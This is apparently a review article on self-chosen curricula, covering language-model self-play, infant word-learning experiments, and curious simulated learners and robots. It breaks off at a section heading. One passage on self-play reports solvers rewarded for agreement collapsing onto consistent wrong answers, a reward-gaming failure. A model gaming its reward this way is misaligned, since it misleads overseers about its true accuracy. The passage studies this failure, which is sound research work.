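If the predicted chance of growing a lion rises from 0.30 to 0.55, the predicted progress on that goal is 0.25. A fall of the same size counts as the same amount of progress, as in the best Minecraft sampler. At the start, the agent chooses all its goals at random. The share of random choices later falls to a fifth, and the agent makes the rest in proportion to each goal's predicted progress.

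Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without human help to reach a 90 per cent success rate on all four kinds of achievable goal. Choosing goals at random and tracking progress on each goal separately both failed to reach it. A method that tracked progress within groups defined by the experimenters learned faster, but one of those groups contained all the impossible goals, so the agent did not have to discover which goals were impossible. On goals the agent had never practiced, MAGELLAN's predicted chance of success was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the method that used the experimenters' groups.

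MAGELLAN couldn't rely on the language model's prior knowledge alone. Before training, the model's representations didn't separate the different kinds of goal, and a version with frozen weights did badly. Gaven and colleagues count no computational overhead for estimating progress because MAGELLAN needs no extra test episodes, but training a second copy of the model takes computation.

*ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) chooses training scenarios by having a language model rate how much further work on each recurring failure would help. It improves an agent's prompts, tools and control code while the model's weights stay fixed. With the same number of attempts, choosing scenarios this way beat a fixed order by 4.4 and 7.5 percentage points on two benchmarks.

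### Dropping problems the model always or never solves

Developers who already have a pool of problems can use a simpler method. The training program can drop any problem that the model always or never solves, because such a problem teaches the model nothing. Alternatively, it can give each problem a weight that shrinks as the model's success rate on it approaches 0 or 1.

How much computation this saves depends on when the program identifies the problems that the model always or never solves. Suppose the model attempts 1,000 problems eight times each, and 600 of them are of this kind. Writing an attempt takes one unit of computation, and training on it takes three.

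| Method | Writing attempts | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every problem | 8,000 | 24,000 | 32,000 |
| Drop 600 after marking the attempts | 8,000 | 9,600 | 17,600 |
| Skip 600 using success rates from an earlier pass | 3,200 | 9,600 | 12,800 |

The second method saves 45 per cent without affecting what the model learns, because the attempts it drops wouldn't have changed the weights. The saving in hours is often smaller, because a model writes one token at a time but can train on a whole attempt at once. The third method saves 60 per cent but relies on success rates that may be out of date.

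R-Zero's filter is stricter, since it also drops questions on which eight or nine of the ten answers agree. Without it, the smaller model's maths average fell from 49.1 to 47.4 and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7. Some of that difference probably comes from removing bad questions and answers, since a question that produces scattered answers is often ambiguous or has a wrong voted answer. Huang and colleagues measured the filter's effect on scores but not on computation. The Solver must write 80,000 answers per round before its training starts, although the same answers also supply the votes.

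### How long the gains last

Like R-Zero, other systems that write their own problems often decline after a few rounds. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), they improve quickly and then collapse as the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) adds that once the tasks contain nothing new the solver can learn, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own output.

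*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested what prevents the collapse. The model wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. Before training, it predicted correctly 14 per cent of the time. A "gate" admitted only programs that ran and printed the same thing twice, much like the validity check in Absolute Zero. Pu and colleagues switched the gate on and off under different rewards. The solver was rewarded either for giving the correct output or for agreeing with its 15 other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, and failure was judged against either the correct output or the output the proposer had claimed.

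| Solver rewarded for | Proposer's tasks judged by | Accuracy with gate | Accuracy without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Correct output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Correct output | Claimed output | not run | 0.6% |
| Agreement | Correct output | 67% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 0.7% |

In this setting, checking the problems mattered more than checking the solutions. A solver rewarded for agreement gets the full reward even if all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer. Without the gate, the model reached this state within about 200 training steps. Rewarding correct outputs didn't prevent the collapse either, because the tasks filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, leaving no stable answer to learn. With the gate on, the solver in the last row improved from 14 to 67 per cent, although nothing checked whether its answers were correct.

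When the gate let through 5 per cent of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44 during training. This damage was hard to see because the solver's test scores did not fall until the gate let through a much larger share. Pu and colleagues found that learning levelled off even with a strict gate, which they attribute to the proposer running out of new kinds of problem.

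*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that gains can continue. It reports 200 rounds of self-play on 3,323 maths problems stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each problem that one copy of the model, the Solver, hadn't yet proved, a second copy, the Conjecturer, wrote a related but easier one. The Conjecturer's reward was the product of two scores. The first was 1 minus the Solver's success rate on the new problem, set to zero for unsolved problems and for the easiest 30 per cent. The second came from a third copy, the Guide, which judged whether the new problem was clearly stated and relevant to the unproved one.

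This method passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7 per cent higher. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights had proved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion weights proved in four attempts at each. By then, the smaller model had trained on these problems and attempted each one about 1,600 times, and a single success was enough for a problem to count as solved. The result shows that self-written exercises can help a model solve a given list of hard problems, a narrower achievement than getting better at maths in general.

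Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

- Without the target problems and the Guide, the Conjecturer wrote many hard exercises, but the Solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.
- Without the Guide alone, the estimated ceiling fell from 67.1 to 65.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the exercises ended up with conclusions that strung together alternatives with "or", compared with less than 10 per cent of the targets.
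- With an untrained Conjecturer, the Solver soon mastered the exercises and ran out of useful ones.

The training method also mattered. With a standard alternative, the Solver's answers lost their variety, and it eventually solved each problem either every time or never. This left the Conjecturer with almost no reward to learn from.

The anchors in this run include the proof checker and the target problems, most of which came from a collection of human maths problems. People also read the generated exercises and rewrote the Guide's instructions to exclude bad exercises. Other systems use different anchors. The model in *Dr. Zero* (2026) writes questions that it answers with a search engine, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the problem-setter a few human examples to work from.

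Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. They prove that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves through it at random can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. But real conjecturers tend to produce needlessly complicated theorems, as Bailey and colleagues' did without the Guide, so Chen and Li designed an improved one.

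### Learners that already know the language

All these models had learned from large amounts of human text before they wrote or chose a task. "Zero data" in Absolute Zero's title means that people supplied no problems for the later training. Gains also depended on what a model knew at the start. Code-specialized Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Llama 3.1, a weaker starting model from Meta, gained 3.2 points from its own problems and 4.5 from problems that people had collected.

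The tests mostly cover maths, programming and general reasoning, and none measures whether a model has learned more words or grammar. They are evidence about self-made curricula for learners that already know a language, but they don't show whether such a curriculum would help a learner acquire one. Pu and colleagues came closest to testing a new language in a control experiment, where they repeated their test with an invented programming language of 15 operations. With the gate on, accuracy rose from 53 per cent to between 60 and 63 per cent. But that language, unlike English, has an interpreter that gives the one correct output for every program.

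Voting would be a poor substitute for a code interpreter, because if a model wrote "goed" in nine out of ten attempts, the vote would confirm "goed". Huang and colleagues say that their method is hard to apply to dialogue and creative writing, where no answer is clearly correct. *J-Zero* (2026) addresses such tasks by training a judge alongside the problem-setter and solver, but the judge relies on a prepared set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as preferred.

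These methods also use a lot of text. Bailey and colleagues' main run generated over 6 billion tokens, or about 4.6 billion words. This is about 46 times the larger BabyLM word limit, which counts generated words too.

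## Learning words by choosing what to hear named

A child who hears a new word can usually see several things it might refer to. If a parent says "spoon" at a table with a spoon, a cup and a banana, the word could mean any of the three. If the child hears "spoon" again the next day beside a spoon, a bowl and a bib, the spoon is the only object that was there both times. Psychologists call learning from such comparisons cross-situational learning. The learner tracks which objects are present when it hears each word, and over many scenes the right pairing becomes the most frequent one.

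Most of what children hear gives them little help in matching words to the things they see. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,441 hours of English-language video filmed from the point of view of 48 children. They used an AI model to classify whether each utterance referred to something visible at that moment. The model classified only 10 per cent of utterances this way, although a sample checked by people suggests the true figure is nearer 16 per cent.

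Frank and colleagues then trained a passive model to match the words with the images. They tested it on picking which of four photographs showed a named object, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The model scored 81.6 per cent after training on all the video, and 88.8 per cent after training only on the tenth in which the speech referred to something in view. These scores depended on a vision system that had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. The model did far worse when its vision system had learned only from the children's video, so a learner must already recognize objects well for clear naming to help much.

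### What a choice can change

When a child points at a spoon and an adult says "spoon", the child doesn't have to compare scenes to work out what the word refers to. Pointing also lets the child choose which word to practice, and a child who already knows "cup" gains more from asking about the spoon. An experiment can test one of these benefits without the other. For example, if the experimenter shows a single object and names it, the word is unambiguous for every child, including those who didn't choose the object.

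Toddlers can often steer what they hear. *Curious Topics* (Keijser, Gelderloos and Alishahi, 2019) cites a 1996 study by Bloom and colleagues of children aged 9 to 24 months talking with their mothers. The child usually spoke first and the mother replied, and mothers tended to stay on the topic the child had introduced.

### Where infants look and what they point at

Choosing what to hear named helps only if the learner chooses something it can learn from. In *The Goldilocks effect* (2012), Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin reported that infants pay most attention to sequences of events that are neither very predictable nor very surprising. They later found the same preference with sounds. An infant with this preference would lose interest in television static, unlike an agent rewarded for prediction error. But the finding doesn't show that infants learn more from the sequences they attend to most.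 In *Active Word Learning through Self-supervision* (2020), Gelderloos, Kamelabad and Alishahi propose that children may be curious about language in the same way, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

In a 2014 study by Begus and colleagues, infants who had pointed at an object remembered what an adult then taught them about it better than infants taught about a different object, as described in *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning* (Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues, 2025). According to *Word learning from a tablet app* (Ackermann, Lo and colleagues, 2020), the infants were 16 months old and were tested on imitating an action, so the result isn't about word learning.

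Infants also point at things that already interest them. In another study that Bazhydai and colleagues cite, 30-month-olds learned more new words from a category they liked, such as cars or animals. Infants might have learned just as much if an adult had noticed what interested them and taught them about it without waiting for them to point.

### Adults choosing four objects at a time

The largest benefit of choice in these experiments appeared in a study of adults. Kachergis, Yu and Shiffrin (2012), in *Actively Learning Nouns Across Ambiguous Situations*, asked 41 students to learn invented names for 18 strange objects. Each of 27 trials showed four objects and played their names in random order, so a single trial never revealed which name went with which object. The students picked the four objects for the next trial in the active condition, while the program picked them in the passive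 condition. Every student completed both conditions, and each object appeared six times in each.

At the end, the students heard each name and chose from all 18 objects. They got 59 per cent right after active learning and 35 per cent after passive learning. Guessing would give under 6 per cent. Choosing helped because the students made consecutive trials overlap. If one trial shows objects A, B, C and D, and the next shows A, E, F and G, only one name occurs in both, so it must belong to A. Each trial on its own was no less ambiguous than in passive learning, since it still had four objects and four names.

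Active learners repeated an average of 1.5 objects from one trial to the next. They got 71 per cent right in the training blocks where they repeated more objects (about 1.9) and 50 per cent right in the rest (about 1.1). But in the passive condition no object ever appeared twice in a row, as some would have in a truly random order. Kachergis and colleagues had also found in earlier work that passive learners do better when the experimenter repeats objects. Some of the 24-point gap may therefore come from the repetition itself rather than from learners choosing it, and a yoked control would have shown how much.

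### Toddlers with yoked partners

Ackermann and colleagues used yoked pairs, and the passive children did better. In their first experiment, 130 German-speaking children aged about 24, 30 or 40 months used a tablet. One child in each pair saw two unfamiliar objects, tapped one and heard its name five times. After four rounds, the child had heard four new names. The passive partner watched the same objects with the same timing but couldn't tap.

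The children then heard a name and tapped one of two objects. In the fitted model, the passive children were right about 79 per cent of the time and the active children about 74 per cent. The groups did not differ when all four objects were on the screen. In the second experiment, with 32 Malay-speaking children aged about 30 months, the passive children again did better at tapping, but the groups' eye movements did not differ reliably.

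One explanation is that the active children had learned the names but kept tapping the objects they liked, as they had during training. Another is that having to choose distracted them. In the second experiment, the passive children looked at the named object for more of the later part of each naming than the active children did.

Bazhydai and colleagues used gaze instead of tapping to record infants' choices. Their study was a registered report, so the journal approved the plan before they collected the data. It tested 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months in three equal groups. In the first group, an infant who looked at one of four unfamiliar objects for 0.7 seconds heard its name. Infants in the second group received a sequence produced by an infant in the first group, and those in the third received a random sequence.

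Afterwards, the infants saw two objects and heard one of the names. Bazhydai and colleagues measured how much hearing the name increased the share of time the infants spent looking at the named object.

| Group | Increase in looking at the right object | Names retained, out of up to four |
|---|---|---|
| Chose by looking | 8.5 points | 1.52 |
| Yoked | 9.8 points | 1.32 |
| Random order | 8.0 points | 1.44 |

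All three groups learned, and the differences between them were well within chance variation. In a Bayesian comparison, the data were about eight times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did, slightly below the threshold of ten the researchers had set for strong evidence.

The procedure left little room for choices to matter. In a first version, infants often chose the same object repeatedly, and on average heard names for only 1.7 of the four objects. Bazhydai and colleagues then prevented infants from choosing an object twice in a row and excluded those who chose fewer than three different objects, so every group heard about eight namings spread over three or four objects, and the groups differed mainly in the order. Skipping known words is one of the main ways that choice could save time outside the laboratory, but infants couldn't do that here because all the objects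 were new.

The yoked studies are therefore good evidence that control alone doesn't help toddlers remember a name, but weaker evidence about a child at home, who knows "cup" but not "spoon". Older children may benefit more from control. Ackermann and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Partridge and colleagues in which children aged three to five learned names for 15 toys on a tablet. Those who controlled the order remembered more names than those who followed a set order, but only in the early parts of the test, which had fewer toys to choose from.

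### Noticing which words are uncertain

A child can skip the words it knows only if it can tell them from the words it doesn't. *Sampling to learn words* (Zettersten and Saffran, 2020) tested whether people choose to hear the names they are unsure of. First, 28 adults saw pairs of cartoon aliens and heard two names each time. Half the aliens appeared with several different partners, so the adults could work out their names by comparing trials. The others always appeared with the same partner, so the adults couldn't tell which name belonged to which. The adults then had four chances to choose an alien for the next trial. They picked one with an ambiguous name 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

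Adults who asked about ambiguous names more often also scored higher on the final test, with a correlation of 0.58, but this doesn't show that asking about those names improved their scores. In a laboratory follow-up, adults became more likely to ask about ambiguous names once they had learned more of the other names, so the higher scorers may have asked about them because they were already learning well.

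In a similar task, 38 children aged four to eight chose the ambiguous aliens 32.9 per cent of the time, almost exactly the 33 per cent expected by chance. They did better on the names that were supposed to be ambiguous than on the others, getting 49 per cent right compared with 34 per cent. Zettersten and Saffran suggest that many children guessed at once which name belonged to which alien. Because the same two aliens kept appearing together, children who guessed wrong saw nothing to contradict their guess and had no reason to feel unsure.

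The researchers then made the contrast easier to notice by showing some new aliens with a familiar animal, such as a dog, so that the unfamiliar name had to be the alien's. The 56 children, aged three to eight, chose the aliens whose names were still ambiguous 63.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, and the preference emerged at about age five. However, they did no better on the names they had asked about than on the others. With only two choices per child, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. The three experiments provide some evidence about what people choose, but none had a passive group, so they can't measure how much choosing improves learning efficiency.

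### A simulated learner that picks its next word

Researchers can control a simulated learner's choices much more closely than a toddler's. Twomey and Westermann (2018) simulated infants learning a visual category from eight training examples, each described by four numbers. Their network learned the category best when it picked examples using a formula for curiosity. Keijser and colleagues applied the same formula to words and photographs, and Gelderloos and colleagues then tested the parts of the formula separately.

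Both studies used 24,670 photographs of everyday scenes containing 86,748 objects, or about 3.5 per photograph. Each object had one name, from a vocabulary of 4,237 words. The learner in Gelderloos and colleagues' study has a production module, which looks at an object and guesses its name, and a comprehension module, which hears a word and gives every object in the photograph a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be the referent. The learner goes through each photograph as follows:

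1. For each object, the production module guesses a name.
2. The comprehension module interprets that guess by scoring all the objects in the photograph.
3. A formula turns these scores into a measure of how much the learner might gain from hearing the object's real name. The learner chooses the object with the highest value.
4. The learner receives the real name. The comprehension module scores the objects again, the program blends them together in proportion to these scores, and the production module tries to recover the name from the blend.
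5. The program adjusts both modules to make the recovery more accurate.

The learner therefore trains by checking whether it can understand and reproduce a word consistently. In step 4, the program passes on only the object's name and ignores the fact that the learner has just picked that object, as if a child had pointed at a spoon, heard "spoon" and forgotten what it was pointing at. The choice affects only which word the learner practices, so any gain comes from practicing better-chosen words, not from reducing ambiguity about what a word refers to.

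Gelderloos and colleagues compared three formulas for step 3. Here n is the number of objects in the photograph and oᵢ is the comprehension module's score for object i. The target tᵢ is 1 for the object being considered and 0 for the others.

novelty = (1/n) Σ |tᵢ − oᵢ|

plasticity = (1/n) Σ oᵢ(1 − oᵢ)

curiosity = (1/n) Σ |tᵢ − oᵢ| · oᵢ(1 − oᵢ)

Novelty measures how wrong the learner is, and plasticity measures how easily its scores would change. The scores come from an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1. Its slope is oᵢ(1 − oᵢ), so a training step moves a score of 0.5 much more than one of 0.95. Curiosity is the product of novelty and plasticity, averaged over the objects.

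Suppose a photograph shows a cup and a spoon. The name the learner produces for the cup gives each object a score of 0.5. The name it produces for the spoon gives the spoon 0.05 and the cup 0.95, so the learner is confident but wrong.

| Object considered | Its own score | Score of the other object | Novelty | Plasticity | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
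| Spoon | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.045 |

For the spoon, both differences are 0.95 and both slopes are 0.0475, so curiosity is 0.95 × 0.0475, or about 0.045. A learner guided by novelty asks about the spoon, where it is most wrong but a training step would change little. It will probably still be wrong the next time it sees the photograph, and will ask about the spoon again. A learner guided by curiosity asks about the cup, for which curiosity is almost three times as high.

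A learner using plasticity would also choose the cup here, but plasticity is the same whether the learner leans toward the right answer or the wrong one. It is 0.21 when an object's own score is 0.7 and the other's is 0.3, and also when those scores are reversed. Curiosity is 0.063 in the first case and 0.147 in the second, so a learner using curiosity chooses the object it is getting wrong.

Gelderloos and colleagues trained 20 learners with each formula and 20 that chose objects at random, each from different starting weights. Every learner went through the training photographs 40 times and heard one name per photograph each time. The table shows average accuracy on new photographs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The last row gives the score from guessing for comprehension, and the score from always answering with the most common word for production.

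| Choice of object | Comprehension | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.546 (0.075) | 0.209 (0.014) |
| Plasticity | 0.512 (0.104) | 0.180 (0.022) |
| Novelty | 0.287 (0.003) | 0.121 (0.008) |
| Curiosity | 0.663 (0.019) | 0.213 (0.005) |
| Baseline | 0.286 | 0.089 |

Compared with random choice, curiosity improved comprehension by almost 12 percentage points, far more than the variation between runs could explain. It changed production by just 0.4 points, which is only slightly larger than the standard error of that difference. Production is also the harder task, because the learner has to pick from thousands of words rather than from the two to ten objects in a photograph.

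In comprehension, learners guided by novelty did well on their training photographs but no better than chance on new ones. Gelderloos and colleagues think that a learner seeking its worst mistakes keeps finding exceptions, such as objects with unusual names, and memorizes them instead of learning what generalizes. This vocabulary has many exceptions because half its words occur no more than twice.

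The reason the product works when neither part does is less clear. Using the learners that had trained on random choices, the researchers compared which objects the three formulas would have picked in 1,000 photographs. Before training, curiosity and novelty picked the same object in 954 of them. After one pass through the training data, they matched in only 268, while curiosity and plasticity matched in 572. In 302 photographs, curiosity picked an object that neither of the others did. By the end of training, that number had fallen to 171, and curiosity mostly matched plasticity.

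### What the simulated saving consists of

All the learners heard the same number of names during training, about 900,000, so the comparison is fair by that measure. But the curious learners did more computation because they had to name and interpret every object in a photograph before choosing one. The vision system was not part of the learning because it had already learned to recognize objects from a large collection of labeled images.

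The study by Keijser and colleagues suggests that much of the benefit is reliability. Their learner was similar, but the program told it the right object after each guess. Of the 20 curious learners, 19 ended with a comprehension accuracy between 0.72 and 0.75. The best eight random learners reached 0.68 to 0.73, but others stopped improving below 0.5, and some barely beat chance. Reliability matters more for a child, who gets only one run, than for an engineer, who could train several random learners and keep the best.

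After a single pass, the curious learners already scored between 0.49 and 0.61, apart from one failed run, while the random learners were still around chance. Keijser and colleagues suggest that a curious learner may concentrate on common words first and move on once it knows them, whereas a random learner keeps hearing "man" and "shirt" long after it has learned them. They did not check whether this happened.

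If it is, a designer could get much the same effect from a fixed schedule that introduces common words first and then cuts back on them. The results show that curious choices produce better training data than random ones. Neither study included a yoked network, though, so the results don't show that the learner has to make the choices itself. Gelderloos and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that researchers would have to study real conversations to find out whether children choose topics this way.

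### Finding words that almost nobody says

The simulated learners could choose only among the objects in front of them. A child can also go somewhere else, and this may matter more for rare words. In ordinary language, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Hidaka, Torii and Kachergis (2017), in *Quantifying the impact of active choice in word learning*, calculated how this distribution affects a learner that needs to hear each word with its object only once to learn it.

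Suppose the learner has to pick up 60,000 words, roughly an adult's vocabulary, from random namings. If all the words are equally common, it needs about 660,000 namings on average to hear every word at least once:

60,000 × ln 60,000 ≈ 660,000

Under Zipf's law, the rarest word comes up about 1.4 times in a million namings. Learners may need to hear as many as 10.8 million namings for 99 per cent of them to encounter every word. That is 206 an hour, eight hours a day for 18 years, which Hidaka and colleagues consider impossible.

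As a rough check, children in the recordings of Frank and colleagues heard an average of 697 utterances an hour. If 10 to 16 per cent of these referred to something in view, the children heard 70 to 110 namings an hour, and the passive learner would fall short by a factor of two or three. The shortfall is moderate, and people also learn many of their 60,000 words from reading and conversation without seeing what the words refer to.

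Hidaka and colleagues then let the learner choose where to go. For example, one of 100 places might be a workshop where one naming in 1,000 is "chisel", a word that occurs nowhere else. A learner that divides its time equally hears "chisel" once in 100,000 namings. If it spends half its time in the workshop, it hears the word once in 2,000 namings, or 50 times as often. But the other 99 places share the remaining time, so it hears their words only about half as often. The best plan divides time among the places so that the word the learner hears least is as frequent as possible.

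For a realistic case, they used a database of photographs showing 3,458 kinds of object in 1,111 kinds of scene. A learner that visited every kind of scene equally often would encounter the rarest object about 8 times in a billion. With the best mix of scenes, it would encounter the rarest about 2 times in a million, or 235 times as often. The time needed to hear every word falls by the same factor.

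This factor depends on the goal of hearing every word. A learner that wanted only the thousand most common words would save much less, because it hears those often wherever it goes. The calculation also assumes that the learner can move freely between any two kinds of scene and knows in advance what each contains. The second assumption made little difference in a simulation with 1,000 objects and 100 scenes, where a learner that estimated the contents of each scene as it went along was about as fast as one that knew them from the start.

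The review *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) takes the result to mean that self-directed control was necessary for learning a full vocabulary in a realistic time. But the model requires a good mix of scenes, which the learner need not choose itself. A parent who takes a child to the zoo, or reads it a picture book about a workshop, changes the mix in the same way, and Hidaka and colleagues mention a helpful teacher as an alternative to a self-directed learner. The simulated learner also gets no help from words it already knows, whereas a child who knows "hammer" and "saw" can probably guess what kind of thing a chisel is.

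### From names to grammar

All these studies measure how well learners match names with objects. Keijser and colleagues removed articles, possessives, numbers and colors from the descriptions of their photographs, then reduced each description to a single word. They also left out descriptions of several objects. Gelderloos and colleagues used the same data, so neither learner encountered plurals, verb endings or word order.

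Verbs are harder to learn than nouns. If a child points at a dog chasing a ball, the adult might say "dog", "ball", "chase" or "run". Frank and colleagues note that children probably need much more help from the surrounding sentence to learn verbs than to learn nouns.

Even with nouns, one example doesn't show how far the word extends. A child who hears a Dalmatian called "dog" has to find out whether the word also covers poodles and rabbits. A learner can do this by making membership queries, which ask whether the word applies to a particular thing. In *Active information-seeking in support of learning extensions of novel words* (2023), Zettersten, Cutler and Lew-Williams let 200 adults choose one more picture to have named after seeing, for example, three Dalmatians called "sibu". Choosing a different breed of dog would test whether the word is broader, while choosing another Dalmatian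 would probably just confirm the narrow meaning.

The adults made confirming choices 62 per cent of the time and chose a picture one level broader only 24 per cent of the time. Those who confirmed more were less accurate when they later had to pick out everything the word applied to. This correlation may arise partly because people who were better at the task also made better choices.

In *Children explore conservatively when learning novel word extensions*, Zettersten, Chen and Lew-Williams compared 83 children aged five to eight with 60 adults and found that both groups preferred confirming choices to about the same extent. The youngest children often picked the item most like the one they had already seen. People who ask only about cases they expect a word to fit will rarely hear "no", so they lose much of the advantage that queries have over positive examples.

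Grammar would be harder to ask about without words. A child can point at a chisel but not at a past tense or the word order of a question, and adults' replies to the child's own sentences are an unreliable guide. The frequency argument might partly carry over, since a child who asks for a bedtime story will hear kinds of sentence that rarely come up at meals. But common endings and words such as "the" occur in almost every setting, so choosing the setting would do little to help a child learn them.

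Choice could still help children learn grammar indirectly. A child who knows the nouns in "the dog chased the cat" is more likely to work out what the verb means and how word order affects the meaning. This fits Frank's suggestion that children learn faster as they grow because they use the language they already have. To test whether choice has this effect, researchers would have to let some children choose which words they learn, teach yoked partners the same words, and then measure how well both groups understand new sentences.

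## Learning sentences by acting and asking questions

A child can push a cup across the table and hear an adult say "you pushed the cup", so it hears a verb it couldn't have asked about by pointing. If it lifts the cup instead, it hears a different sentence. *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026) gave a simulated robot this kind of experience and tested whether curiosity helped it learn commands.

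The robot looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels and an arm that turns at two joints. It has a camera with 16 by 16 pixels, 16 touch sensors, and a sense of where its arm is. Each command consists of a verb (watch, be near, touch the top, push forward, push left or push right), one of six colors and one of five shapes, which makes 180 commands. The robot trained on 60 of them, and the other 120 served as a test. An episode goes as follows:

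1. The program places two objects at random. One is the object in the command, and the other has a random color and shape.
2. At every step, the robot receives the command and sets the speed of its wheels and joints.
3. Whenever the robot achieves any possible goal, a tutor's voice names it. If the command is "touch the top red pillar" and the robot pushes a green cone to the left, the tutor says "push left green cone".
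4. The robot earns a reward if it achieves the commanded goal, and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 30 steps.
5. The program stores the episode, then trains the robot's networks on 32 episodes drawn from the latest 256.

The "voices" are codes for silence and 17 words, with "touch the top" counted as one word, so the robot doesn't have to pick words out of a stream of sound.

### Success, surprise and varied movement

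The robot has a world model that predicts its next sensations, including the tutor's words. The model describes the current situation with a set of uncertain numbers. It forms one belief about them before each observation, p, and another afterwards, q. The policy learns to maximize the sum over time of

r + Σ ηᵢ · KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ) + α · H

The first term, r, is the reward for carrying out the command. The second is the Kullback–Leibler measure of information gain, which the program computes separately for each sense i and weights by ηᵢ. The third term, H, is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the robot spreads its choices over more movements. The constant α sets the weight of this term.

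Suppose the robot pushes a pole for the first time and the tutor names the action. The mean of one variable in the robot's beliefs about the tutor's voice moves from 0 to 2, while its standard deviation stays at 1. The information gain is 2²/2 = 2, which adds 0.6 to the reward at a weight of 0.3. Later, when the world model predicts those words with a mean of 1.8, the gain is only (2 − 1.8)²/2 = 0.02 and the bonus is 0.006.

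Training the world model reduces the same divergence that the policy tries to increase. The model's loss is

F = KL(q ‖ p) − (expected log-probability of the next observation)

Tinker and colleagues derive both formulas from active inference, a theory that explains perception and action as ways of minimizing a quantity called free energy.

This information gain measures what the agent learns about its current situation, not how much the world model's weights change as it learns how the world works. A robot can therefore earn a bonus in every episode by turning round to see which object is behind it, even when it has nothing left to learn about objects. Television static should hold its attention less, because the loss penalizes the model for storing a pattern that doesn't help predict what comes next.

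### Curiosity about the tutor's words

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained ten robots at each of three levels of curiosity. All the robots heard the tutor, earned the reward for success and received the bonus for varied movement. The levels differed only in the weights on information gain, which are listed in the preprint's supplement.

| Curiosity | Vision | Touch | Arm position | Tutor's voice | Success on untrained commands |
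|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| Senses only | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0 | shown only as a curve |
| Senses and tutor | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 85.1% |

After 60,000 episodes, success was higher at each level of curiosity, with robots curious only about their senses in the middle. The most interesting comparison for language learning is between the last two rows, which differ only in whether the tutor's words can earn a bonus. The paper gives no figure for the difference in success between them.

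The robots without curiosity were still improving at 60,000 episodes. After 120,000 they reached 80.8 per cent, nearly as high as the curious robots had reached after 60,000. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity speeds up learning but isn't necessary for it.

The world model may matter more than curiosity. A standard reinforcement learning agent with memory but no world model succeeded on almost none of the untrained commands. When it had to learn only "watch", "be near" and "push forward", its success rate rose to about 59 per cent. The incurious robots did far better on all six verbs, and they had a world model that learned to predict the tutor's words whether or not those words earned a bonus. The standard agent was also smaller and differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

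Midway through training, the curious robots often ignored the command and knocked objects over. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a press release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, compares this to play. The reward is a simpler explanation, since a falling object changes what the robot sees and feels in ways it can't yet predict.

The robots mastered the trained commands well before they could carry out untrained ones. Tinker and colleagues looked at how the network represented commands halfway through training and at the end. Halfway through, the pattern formed by the six verbs was still irregular, mainly for "touch the top", "push left" and "push right". By the end, the verbs formed the same pattern for every color, which suggests that the network was storing verb and color separately. A robot that stores them separately can combine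 "push left" and "yellow" without having practiced them together.

In another test, the fully trained robot saw the room only at the first step and then relied on its own predictions. It still touched the top of a yellow pillar. A half-trained robot moved towards an object that didn't exist.

### Fewer words, worse generalization

The second experiment reduced the vocabulary. With four verbs, four colors and three shapes there are 48 possible commands, and the robots again trained on a third of them. They learned the 16 trained commands about as well as before, but their success on untrained commands was only 29 per cent. (OIST's press release gives 25 per cent, the figure from an early version of the paper.)

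One reason may be that each word appeared in fewer combinations. Each verb appeared in an average of ten trained commands with the full vocabulary, but only four with the smallest. The robots also had about 3,750 episodes for each of the smallest vocabulary's 16 commands, compared with 1,000 for each of the full vocabulary's 60. This made it easier to memorize whole commands, so the robots had less need to work out what each word contributed. To separate the effects of vocabulary size and number of combinations, researchers could train robots with all 17 words on only 16 commands. Each word would still appear nearly three times on average.

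Tinker and colleagues suggest that the number of examples a learner needs may grow with the total number of words (6 + 6 + 5 = 17) instead of the number of possible combinations (6 × 6 × 5 = 180). This would partly explain how children generalize from a small fraction of the possible sentences. The results give some support to this, because the same fraction of commands was enough for the large vocabulary but far too little for the small one. But the number of training commands grew from 16 to 60 while the vocabulary grew only from 11 to 17 words, so the experiment doesn't show that it would be enough to increase examples in proportion to words.

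All the robots in the vocabulary experiment were curious, so the experiment can't show whether curiosity helps more when the language is more varied. The press release still presents curiosity combined with varied language as a key to how toddlers learn.

### Two commands with swapped meanings

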